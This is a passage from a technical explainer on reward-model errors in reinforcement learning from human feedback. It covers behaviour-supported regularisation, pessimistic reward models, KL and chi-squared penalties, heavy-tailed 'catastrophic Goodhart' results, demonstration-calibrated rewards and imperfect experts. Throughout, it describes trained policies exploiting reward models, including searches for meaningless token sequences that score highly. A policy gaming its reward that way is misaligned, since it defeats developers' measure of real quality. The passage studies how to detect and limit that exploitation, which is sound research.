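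Training a policy on a reward model can be a misleading way to judge that model. If the policy learned from expert recordings, it may succeed without any help from the reward model, even one that undervalues everything the expert does. Li and colleagues suggest also training with wrong rewards, as a control. If a policy trained on R-hat reaches 90% success and one trained on zeros reaches 88%, the reward model has contributed very little. They also note that broader data raises the best achievable result but makes the agent more sensitive to errors in the reward. A reward model that seemed fine on narrow expert data may therefore fail once developers add more varied recordings.

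### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, adapted these ideas to language models. The agent in their method, BSPO, does generate new answers, but the reward model's training data is fixed, so they treat the source of that data as the behaviour policy. The method works as follows:

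1. Train one network to do two jobs: score answers, and predict the next token in the answers from the reward model's training data. The second output is an estimate of b.
2. Let the language model write answers, and score them.
3. Train a value network to predict the final score from a partial answer. If b gives the latest token a probability below 1 in 10,000, replace the prediction's target with −15, which is lower than any real score.
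4. Update the language model with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, using these values. Return to step 2.

In terms of Q, the rule is

Q(s, a) = the usual formula if b(a | s) is above the threshold, and the lowest possible value otherwise

Unlike a KL penalty, this rule doesn't distinguish between common and rare actions as long as both are above the threshold. With the mediocre data in the earlier table, A has a share of 1%, so it counts as supported. Once its score is right, the best policy under this rule always picks A and earns 10, compared with 8.1 under the KL penalty. (The published algorithm has an optional KL term as well, which would reduce this advantage.)

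Dai and colleagues first tested whether the threshold identifies answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models on its labels. In one run, the small model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when the new answer had only supported tokens, and on 58.10% when it had at least one unsupported token. Two repeats gave 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%.

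They then trained Alpaca-7B, an older language model, with small reward models of three sizes. BSPO reached the highest gold score at all three sizes, while most of the other methods eventually raised the small model's score but lowered the gold score. In a separate test, GPT-4o judged the answers in place of a gold model. The table gives Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins. The starting model was rated 1,178.

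| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,182 | 1,164 |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 1,202 | 1,195 |
| BSPO | 1,225 | 1,254 |

BSPO's final model won 61.5% of comparisons with the starting model, and PPO's won 46.8%.

### The cost of lowering values outside the data

Dai and colleagues prove that, when calculations are exact, their method keeps improving its policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported actions. If the ideal policy uses unsupported actions, the theorem does not limit the resulting loss in performance.

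The earlier coding agent can patch around a bug for 0.6 per step or run the tests first for a J of 0.9. Suppose the reward model is now completely right, but the people in the data never ran the tests. The rule gives testing first a value of 0, the lowest reward, so the agent patches. The training method now undervalues testing even though the reward model does not, and regret is 0.3, the same as when the reward model scored the test run at −4.

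Long answers are more likely to be penalised, because one unsupported token is enough. If each token of an excellent 200-token answer independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, only 13% of such answers avoid the penalty. The accuracy figures do not show that these answers should be penalised, because the unsupported answers in that test came from a policy trained to get high scores from the reward model. Those answers probably included many exploits, and an expert's unusual answers may be quite different.

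Developers can measure how much expert behaviour the method excludes by running held-out expert answers through the behaviour model and counting how many contain a token below the threshold. If 40% do, the method will steer the agent away from those answers, however R-hat scores them. Training the behaviour model on the demonstrations would lift the restriction, but the reward model's scores for those answers would still be unchecked, so the answers also need human comparisons.

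Jiang and Xie's argument about lower bounds implies that a pessimistic method can still compete with the best policy the data covers, but this does not establish how much better the ideal policy would have been.

### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

Another approach is to build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, take an ordinary reward model and adjust it to minimise

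(score of its favourite answer − score of a reference answer) + weight × loss on the human comparisons

The favourite is the answer that the reward model scores highest among 64 sampled from a base model. In each round, the method finds the current favourites and lowers their scores relative to the reference answers, while the second term keeps the reward model consistent with human comparisons. Overrated answers should then stop scoring above the reference answers, unless the comparisons support their higher scores.

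Like other forms of pessimism, this lowers the scores of excellent answers that the comparisons don't support. Suppose nobody has compared A with anything, the model correctly scores it at 10, and each score can change separately. Lowering A's score then reduces the first term without changing the second, so the score falls until it equals the next-best option's. Comparisons of other answers prevent this only if they determine the value of A's features, as in the earlier example with four options.

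Xu and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 has a similar limit. It bounds the loss relative to any policy that picks the best of n samples from the base model under some reward function. The bound is proportional to (C² + 1) / √N, where N is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly they cover the best-of-n policy. The theorem also assumes that the reward model's network could represent the true reward. Even if C is small, the bound does not cover the loss relative to an expert's answer that the base model would practically never write.

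In the experiments, one-billion-parameter models summarised Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared the results with human summaries. Choosing the best of 64 samples won 39.2% of comparisons with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with the original. The results for PPO were:

| Reward model | Without a KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Pessimistic | 40.8% | 36.0% |

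The pessimistic model prevents the collapse in the first column, but its best policy won 40.8%, only 0.6 points more than the 40.2% won by the best policy from the ordinary model with an ordinary penalty. More interestingly, the 40.8% policy had a KL divergence from the reference of 114, compared with 9.2 for the 40.2% policy, so there are good policies far from the reference that a KL penalty would exclude. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8.

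### Starting from recorded states

Demonstrations can also provide starting points for an agent's practice. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) starts training episodes partway through recorded trajectories. This is easy for text because the method can cut a recorded answer at a random point and have the language model continue from there. The reward model scores the result, and a KL penalty still applies.

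Resetting an agent to an expert's states helps because the agent may almost never reach them by itself. If a policy takes the expert's first step once in a thousand runs, 10,000 ordinary runs give it about ten chances to practise what follows. With resets, every run can start after that step.

Chang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same summarisation task, with resets to human-written summaries. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the human ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for ordinary PPO. The two models diverged from the reference by nearly the same amount (16.8 and 16.3). In a single-seed comparison, the win rate rose from 60.7% without resets to 66.5% when half the runs used them and 68.5% when all did, with a small dip at three quarters.

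Resets don't correct a reward model that undervalues the expert's states. The agent visits those states in training, gets low scores for good continuations, and learns to do something else. But the visits produce behaviour that people can label, in states the agent would otherwise avoid. This side effect could be valuable, because retraining the reward model on the agent's own runs normally misses options that the model underrates. Chang and colleagues did not collect such labels.

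The theory requires strong coverage, meaning that the fine-tuned starting model must give reasonable probability to every whole trajectory of the target policy, not just to its individual states and actions, because people judge whole trajectories. It also assumes that the recorded states come from the starting model, but the experiments used human summaries.

### Overconfident models of the expert

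All penalties of this kind depend on an estimate of the behaviour policy, which can be badly wrong away from the data. Rudner and colleagues studied this in robot control, where the usual model of an expert is a neural network that outputs an average action and a variance. When they fitted the network to demonstrations, its variance collapsed towards zero in states the expert never visited, so its predictions were most confident where it had the least data.

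The KL penalty then explodes, because it contains the term

(agent's average action − model's average action)² / (2 × model's variance)

For a difference of 0.5, this term is 12.5 if the model's standard deviation is 0.1, and 1,250 if it is 0.01. A term that large strongly pushes the agent to copy what is only a guess about the expert, and training becomes unstable.

Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data. They then compared several models that had the same average actions and differed only in their variances. On a door-opening task with a simulated hand, agents trained with the Gaussian process's variances succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while those trained with the alternatives never passed 20%. The alternatives all had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum was not enough.

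Later work has mostly moved to other settings. According to Chang and colleagues, Tiapkin and colleagues proved in 2023 that a KL penalty towards an imitation of a good expert reduces the trial and error needed in small or linear environments. Language models choose from a list of tokens, so they have no variance to collapse, but BSPO still depends on estimated probabilities for rare tokens. Dai and colleagues found similar results for probability thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Training improved more slowly at 1 in 1,000, which probably rules out legitimate tokens, and at 1 in 10 million, which probably lets unfamiliar ones through.

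Rudner and colleagues relax the penalty away from the data so that the agent can explore, whereas BSPO assigns the lowest possible value there. Exploration made sense in the robot tasks because the simulator supplied the true reward, which would immediately reveal a bad action. With a learned reward model, exploration would let the agent find both the expert's better methods and exploits of the model, and no one could distinguish them by score alone.

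## KL penalties to a reference model

Developers can sample as many new answers as they want from a language model during training, so it doesn't have to learn from fixed data alone. They still usually keep it close to a reference policy, and the standard tool is a KL penalty.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, training maximises

average R-hat − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the penalty weight. In practice, as the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, developers often estimate the penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the two policies, and the reward model's score arrives at the end of the answer.

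The best policy under this objective is

π*(answer) = π_ref(answer) × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) restates the short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives score = β × log(π* / π_ref) + β × log Z. If we substitute this for the score, the objective becomes

β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

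The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

An answer that scores β points more than another therefore has its relative odds multiplied by e, or about 2.7.

### The penalty in the three-option example

Suppose the reference policy picks A 5% of the time, B 90% and C 5%, and β is 2. The faulty reward model scores A, B and C at 5, 6 and 6.5, while their true rewards are 10, 6 and 1.

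| | Reference | Trained on the faulty model | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (expert's) | 5% | 3.0% | 29.0% |
| B (ordinary) | 90% | 90.5% | 70.7% |
| C (exploit) | 5% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Average true reward | 5.95 | 5.80 | 7.14 |

Without a penalty, an agent trained on the faulty model always picks C and earns 1. The penalty limits the loss to 0.15 points relative to the reference. But training still makes the agent pick A less often, and the average model score doesn't show this because it rises slightly, from 5.98 to 6.00.

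The penalty can't reveal it either, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the two policies give each answer, not on A's true reward. If A were really worth 5, training would produce the same policy.

The penalty also limits the agent when the reward model is right. An agent that always picked A would have a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0, from the reference. Its penalty would be 6 points, more than A's 4-point lead over B. For the agent to pick A as often as B, A would have to lead by 2 × log 18 = 5.8 points. If the reference gave A only once in a million answers, the necessary lead would be about 27 points.

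A different weight doesn't solve both problems:

| β | Average true reward, faulty model | Average true reward, correct model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.92 | 6.15 |
| 2 | 5.80 | 7.14 |
| 1 | 5.66 | 9.01 |
| 0.5 | 5.37 | 9.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.54 | 10.00 |

With the faulty reward model, every penalty weight gives a worse result than the reference model's 5.95, because the reward model ranks the three options in reverse. The smallest weight is best when the reward model is correct. Developers therefore need to know how good the reward model is before they can choose a weight, and they can't learn that from the scores.

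Correcting individual scores helps more. With β = 2, correcting only C's score raises the average true reward from 5.80 to 6.11, while correcting only A's raises it to 6.87.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the problem more generally. It splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and the solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of both. It also gives a two-answer example in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive before training.

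### When errors have heavy tails

In the example, the model's errors are only a few points. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens if the errors on a few answers are enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the reference model's answers have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference at the same time. A tail is heavy if the probability of scoring above a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises.

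The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c / t, while keeping their relative probabilities the same. These answers then contribute at least c / t × t = c to the average score. As t grows, the policy departs from the reference model less often, but the contribution stays at least c.

The table shows the KL penalty for this policy when c = 10. The reference model's chance of a score above t is 1 / t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

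| Threshold t | Policy's share of answers above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 | 1,000,000 |

The KL divergence stays near 10 with a light tail but falls towards zero with a heavy one, so no penalty weight stops the exploit in the heavy-tailed case. Chi-squared divergence grows even with a heavy tail.

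If the high scores come from errors, the policy's true reward can be no higher than the reference's while its score can rise without limit, because almost all its answers match the reference's and the rest are exploits. Kwa and colleagues note that this weakness of KL remains if developers apply the penalty to visited states instead of actions.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They can't exist if the reward function has a maximum score. A model with a limited context length has only finitely many possible answers, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but the argument still applies approximately if they behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over a wide enough range.

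### Light tails and errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. Weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit if true reward and error are independent, both have light tails, and true reward has no upper limit. If the tails are thin enough for Z to stay finite, the formula for the solution shows why. The factor exp(score / β) splits into exp(true reward / β) × exp(error / β), and because true reward and error are independent, the second factor does not affect which levels of true reward the policy favours.

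A reward model that undervalues excellent answers breaks the independence assumption, because its errors are related to true reward. Errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of true reward. In an example from the paper, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the model makes errors only on answers with true rewards between −1 and 1. As we select for ever higher scores, we get almost exclusively mediocre answers with large positive errors, because excellent answers, though scored correctly, are much rarer.

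Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the written texts looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous as to whether the tails were heavy or light.

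They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, but would gain less than 0.03 points of average score, which is very little for that much divergence. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the models are now old.

Earlier experiments found that too much optimisation lowers true quality even with a KL penalty. Since the tails looked light, Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed reward models has worked as well as it has.

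### Chi-squared penalties for preference learning

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared one when learning from a fixed set of comparisons. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that doesn't train a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the solution formula to get the policy's implied score for an answer, β × log(π / π_ref), and fits these scores to the human comparisons.

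Their method, χPO, changes one line. It replaces log(π / π_ref) with

π / π_ref + log(π / π_ref)

The first term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, and the second to a KL penalty that the derivation needs for technical reasons. The combined penalty greatly reduces how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. If scores range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a KL penalty alone allows the probability to rise by a factor of up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000), while the combined penalty allows a factor of about 11.

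In one of their examples, half of the reference model's answers are ordinary ones worth 0.5. One rare answer is worth 1 and another is worth 0, each with probability 1 / (2n), where n is the number of comparisons. All other answers are worth 0. The comparisons can easily miss both rare answers, and the reward model may then swap their scores. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL solution gives the bad answer 96% of the time. A plain chi-squared penalty with the same weight gives it 0.35% of the time and the ordinary answer otherwise. A larger KL weight would help here, but Huang and colleagues construct a more complicated case in which every KL weight fails.

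Neither penalty leads the policy to the good answer in this example. The chi-squared solution gives that answer a probability of exactly zero because its score is too low. Huang and colleagues accept this because the data contains no information about the good answer, and they aim only to do as well as the ordinary one.

Their general guarantee has the same limit. Up to constant factors, the loss relative to any comparison policy is at most

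√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε² / β

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on differences between the reference's answers, and C is the average, over the comparison policy's answers, of that policy's probability divided by the reference's. The proof splits the loss into undervaluation of the comparison policy and overvaluation of the trained one, both measured relative to the reference. The term β × C is the undervaluation that the penalty adds. If the reference gives the ideal answer 5% of the time, C is 20. If it gives that answer once in a million times, C is a million and the guarantee is useless.

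In the three-option example with β = 2, a chi-squared penalty gives an average true reward of 5.87 with the faulty reward model, slightly better than KL's 5.80. With the correct one, it gives 6.40, compared with 7.14 for KL, because the agent picks A only 10% of the time. The chi-squared penalty is stricter, so it prevents more damage from C but also makes A harder to reach.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO and DPO on summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline:

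| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the margin of error at the usual setting (first row). χPO mainly protects developers who choose too small a weight or train for too long.

### Testing stronger penalties on heavy tails

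Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed up the result on heavy tails in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, using Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL, order 2 equals log(1 + chi-squared), and higher orders penalize large probability ratios more severely. They prove that, for orders above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the gain in score. The proof covers many heavy tails, but not those that shrink as slowly as 1 / t³.

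They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, which ordinary reward models appear to lack, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but makes extreme scores far more extreme. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as training continued. With orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off.

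In a second experiment, the policy searched for meaningless token sequences that an eight-billion-parameter reward model scored highly, and these exploits produced heavy tails without any artificial change. The contrast between KL and orders 2 and 4 was the same.

All the penalties had a weight of 1, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so part of the difference may come from a stronger penalty. The theory for KL is also incomplete. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for flawed reward models with light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails for future work.

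### Losing good answers during training

The formula for π* describes the policy at the end of training, but a KL penalty can also fail during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a basic policy-gradient algorithm with a correct reward. They construct a case where the reference model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet training first drives the probability of that answer almost to zero. The average reward rises throughout because the policy shifts toward mediocre answers, as described earlier. Recovering the best answer can then take exponentially many steps.

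A KL penalty to the starting model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the final policy to be nearly ideal, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has almost disappeared. The paper addresses this by regularly resetting the reference to the latest policy, so that a strong penalty can keep each stage of training short and stable.

Resets remove both the limit on improvement and the protection against a bad reward model. If each stage reaches its optimum, the exponential factors multiply, so k stages with weight β end at the same policy as one stage with weight β / k. In the three-option example, two stages with β = 2 are equivalent to one with β = 1, and four are equivalent to one with β = 0.5. With the correct reward model, the average true reward rises from 7.14 after one stage to 9.01 after two and 9.98 after four. With the faulty model, it falls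 from 5.80 to 5.66 and 5.37.

In practice, resets can still help with learned rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared them with a fixed KL penalty and with a KL penalty whose weight shrinks each round as β / k, which has the same optimum as the resets. The shrinking penalty beat the fixed one, and resets beat both. According to the paper, this is because a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model proved good in the previous round.

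### KL terms in current training recipes

Developers still commonly use a KL term with learned reward models, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) describes it as typical. Practice varies much more for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model, keeps the KL penalty but adds it directly to the training loss, using an algorithm called GRPO. The older algorithm PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects a bias in how GRPO estimates the penalty and varies its strength by subject. The DeepSeek team found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Two other open recipes from 2025, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, omit the penalty.

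The penalty's weight is often very small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for training on checkable answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty applies to the whole answer, the optimal policy's odds of answering correctly are e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times the reference model's. A penalty this weak hardly restricts the final policy, so it probably mainly affects how training proceeds.

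Some experiments support this. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the KL weight on tokens the model already predicted with fairly high confidence. Scores on a programming test were 26.6 with no penalty, 29.4 with a weight of 0.001 and 26.2 with 0.005. Without the penalty, the model's answers became repetitive and training was unstable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term on tasks where rewards were rare. The reference there was the recent policy that had generated the current batch of answers, so the term limited the size of each update but did not keep the model close to its starting point.

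Dropping the penalty makes sense if a program can reliably check the answers, because the policy then has few errors to exploit and may need to move far from the reference to perform well. With a learned reward model, the penalty still serves its original purpose of limiting this exploitation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation but may require more training steps. These methods are all published, mostly for open models, and the companies with the strongest closed models rarely disclose such settings.

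### Aiming for the demonstration's score

Instead of limiting how far the policy moves, one can limit how high a score it aims for. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Reward Calibration from Demonstration, or RCfD. For each prompt, the agent's reward is

−( R-hat(prompt, answer) − R-hat(prompt, demonstration) )²

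The highest possible reward is 0, which the agent gets when its answer scores the same as the demonstration. Scoring higher is as bad as scoring lower by the same amount, so the agent has no incentive to look for exploits with extreme scores. Any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt cancels out.

In one experiment, Rita and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. With no KL penalty, the model got nearly the highest possible classifier scores, but a language-model judge rated the naturalness of its text close to zero. RCfD's reviews were about as natural as those of a model that imitated the demonstrations, and more often positive. A KL penalty also gave good results, but only after a search for the right weight. A weight of 0.1 produced the best reviews, while 0.3 came closest to the demonstrations'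 scores.

They then trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. For each demonstration, they used whichever of two generated summaries annotators had preferred. The last column shows the judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the summaries served their purpose.

| | Reward model's score | Length in tokens | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 |
| Imitating the demonstrations | 0.03 | 44 | 0.76 |
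| No penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 |
| KL penalty, tuned weight | 3.92 | 136 | 0.99 |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 |
| RCfD with a length target | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 |

RCfD matched the demonstrations' scores almost exactly without a search for a penalty weight. But its summaries were more than three times as long as the demonstrations, so an equal score doesn't mean similar behaviour. Rita and colleagues fixed this by also using the demonstration's length as a target. Training with no penalty did no visible harm on this task, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well RCfD prevents exploits.

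The method can miss some of the reward model's errors because the reward model sets the target. If the model undervalues the demonstration, the target falls too. The three-option example shows this if we add a fourth option, D, a weak answer with a true reward of 5 that the model scores correctly. The demonstration is A.

| Option | True reward | Model score | RCfD reward with A scored 5 | RCfD reward with A scored 10 |
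|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (expert's) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B (ordinary) | 6 | 6 | −1 | −16 |
| C (exploit) | 1 | 6.5 | −2.25 | −12.25 |
| D (weak) | 5 | 5 | 0 | −25 |

With the faulty score for A, the method correctly steers the agent away from C, but it also steers it away from B and rewards D, the weak answer, as highly as A, the expert's. If the agent already gives D more often than A, policy-gradient training will tend to increase D faster. An agent that settles on D earns 5, less than it would with ordinary answers. With A's score corrected, only A earns the maximum.

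Without D, the agent would choose A even though the reward model undervalues it, because no other option scores 5. RCfD can therefore sometimes recover an undervalued answer that would be lost in ordinary training. This is unlikely to help much with written text, since many answers of different quality share almost any moderate score.

RCfD also makes the score gap useless as a check. Training pushes the policy's score towards the demonstration's, so the gap ends up near zero whether the reward model is right or wrong. In the summarisation experiment, the gap was 0.03 with RCfD and 1.50 with no penalty. Developers who want to use demonstrations both as a check and as targets should therefore do the check first, by measuring the gap on a policy trained without RCfD and having people judge the disagreements.

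## When the expert is not the ideal agent

The score gap compares the trained policy with an expert, while regret compares it with the ideal policy. The two differ by how far the expert falls short of the ideal policy.

### The expert's shortfall

If we subtract and add back the expert's true reward, regret becomes the sum of the expert's shortfall and the expert's true advantage over the trained policy, where

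expert's shortfall = J(π*, R) − J(expert, R)

The true advantage equals the reward model's errors minus the score gap, so

regret = expert's shortfall + undervaluation of the expert + overvaluation of the trained policy − score gap

Developers can compute the score gap, and judges can estimate the two errors. Nobody can measure how far the expert falls short of the ideal policy, because nobody can run that policy. Developers can only set a lower bound on the shortfall, by finding someone or something that does better than the expert.

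The shortfall also weakens what a positive gap proves. The trained policy can't be better than ideal, so it can truly beat the expert by at most the shortfall. Therefore

undervaluation + overvaluation ≥ score gap − expert's shortfall

Suppose the correct reward model scores A, B and C at 10, 6 and 1, and the faulty one scores them at 5, 6 and 6.5. A careless expert who picks A 80% of the time, B 18% and C 2% gets an average reward of 9.1 under the correct model, instead of the 10 from always picking A.

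| | Correct model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy picks | A | C |
| Trained policy's score | 10 | 6.5 |
| Expert's score | 9.1 | 5.21 |
| Score gap | 0.9 | 1.29 |
| Undervaluation + overvaluation | 0 | 9.39 |
| Regret | 0 | 9 |

The gaps are similar, although one reward model is perfect and the other is disastrous. Only a judge can tell the two cases apart, by preferring the agent when the reward model is perfect and the expert when it is disastrous.

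A judge can't help with methods that nobody has demonstrated. Suppose there is another option, X, which is worth 14, but the expert doesn't know about it and the model scores it at 3. If the model's other scores are now correct and the expert always picks A, the agent also picks A. The gap is then zero and the judge sees two identical answers, but regret is 4 because X is worth 4 more than A.

An error this large could not go undetected if the expert behaved more like the ideal policy. By the earlier bound on visit distributions, the model's undervaluation of the two policies differs by at most the total variation between their visits times the range of the model's errors. Here the visits never overlap and the errors range from 0 to 11, so the model could undervalue the ideal policy by up to 11 points even though the expert gets a perfect score. If the visits overlapped by 90%, it could undervalue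 the ideal policy by at most 1.1 points.

### Mistakes and habits

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked ten people to steer a simulated lunar lander to a landing pad. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Anyone who inferred the pad's location by assuming these flights were near-optimal would probably get it wrong. This mistake does little harm to the score-gap check, because a judge can see the crash.

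Bad decisions that sometimes turn out well are harder to spot. In one of Hong and colleagues' simulated gridworlds, an agent can stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross a field of lava to a more valuable goal, and 30% of its moves go in a direction it didn't choose. A demonstrator who underestimates how often this happens heads for the goal even when the waypoint is better. If the goal is worth 3 and the crossing succeeds 30% of the time, crossing earns 0.9 on average, less than the waypoint's 1, but three recordings in ten show the demonstrator earning 3. A judge who sees only one of those three will conclude that the demonstrator chose well and that a correct reward model is wrong. Several runs from the same starting point would reveal the problem.

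Habits that the whole profession shares are worse still, because the judge has them too.

### One demonstrated answer among many

A mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions, but a demonstration shows only one. The usual training method makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, which amounts to copying how often the demonstrator gives each correct answer. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method can fail even in simple cases where the rule for what counts as correct is easy to learn.

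Their own method assumes that the true reward is one of N candidates. Up to constant factors, the loss relative to the demonstrator after m demonstrations is at most

√( Δ × log N / m ) + log N / m

where Δ is the demonstrator's shortfall. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, this is 1.4% for a perfect demonstrator and 5.1% for one who gets 10% less than the best possible reward. The imperfect demonstrator therefore costs the learner twice. The learner may end up 5.1% below a demonstrator who is already 10% below ideal.

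When a task has many correct answers, a reward model can give equally good solutions different scores. If it scores the expert's solution at 7 and an equally good one from the agent at 8, that gap is an error, but choosing the agent's solution loses no true reward.

More seriously, a model can score the demonstrated method correctly but undervalue other good ones. Suppose a type of problem has four good solution methods and the model underrates one. If experts choose evenly among the four, a single demonstration has a 25% chance of showing the underrated method, and five independent demonstrations have a 76% chance of showing it at least once. Demonstrations by five experts who learned from the same textbook are not independent, so it is better to recruit people with different training than to record one person five times.

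### Experts the agent can't follow

An expert can also be better than the agent could ever become. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human drivers, who at a junction understand hand gestures that a self-driving car may not recognise. It also describes a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but can't reach that point, and a robot arm that can bring a peg close to a hole but can't insert it without a sense of touch.

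When the expert is not the ideal agent, the expert's states are the wrong place to look for the agent's best behaviour. Suppose a person inserts the peg by feel and earns 9.5 on average, while the robot earns 6 by a slower method that uses a guide. If the robot took over with the peg already at the hole, it would earn only 2. Even with a perfect reward model, the score gap is 6 − 9.5 = −3.5 and the judge prefers the person. Normally this result would mean that training had failed to find better behaviour, but here the robot has already found the best method available to it.

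The step-by-step calculation is misleading too. Ignoring discounting, the expert's loss when moving the peg to the hole is 6 − 2 = 4, because the robot does badly from there. The loss when inserting it is 2 − 9.5 = −7.5. The calculation flags a good move as a disputed step only because the robot can't finish the task from there. Before attributing a disputed step to the reward model, developers should let the agent practise from the state that follows it. If the agent still can't finish the task, the cause may be its limited ability.

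More demonstrations don't remove this limit. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues analyse a method that picks, from the policies the learner can carry out, the one whose visits are closest to the expert's. On the scale of J, with rewards between 0 and 1, its loss relative to the expert is at most

6 × total variation between the closest policy and the expert + a sampling error

More demonstrations reduce only the sampling error. If the closest policy differs from the expert in 5% of its visits, the bound never falls below 0.3.

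Their remedy is to let the agent practise from a wider range of recorded states, including those of less skilled robots, because the agent is more likely to be able to reach and use these. In their simulated control and locomotion tasks, this worked better than practising only from the expert's states. For checking a reward model, the equivalent is to collect demonstrations under the agent's restrictions, for example by having a person steer the robot while seeing only what its cameras show. Even then the match isn't exact, because two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing faults.

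A similar problem arises when the expert knows things that a language model doesn't. An engineer's answer may explain why the team abandoned a design three years ago, using information that isn't in the prompt. The language model can imitate such an answer only by inventing a reason. A reward model that scores the engineer's answer highly may be responding only to its specific details, and would then reward an invented reason too.

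### Demonstrations that never show trouble

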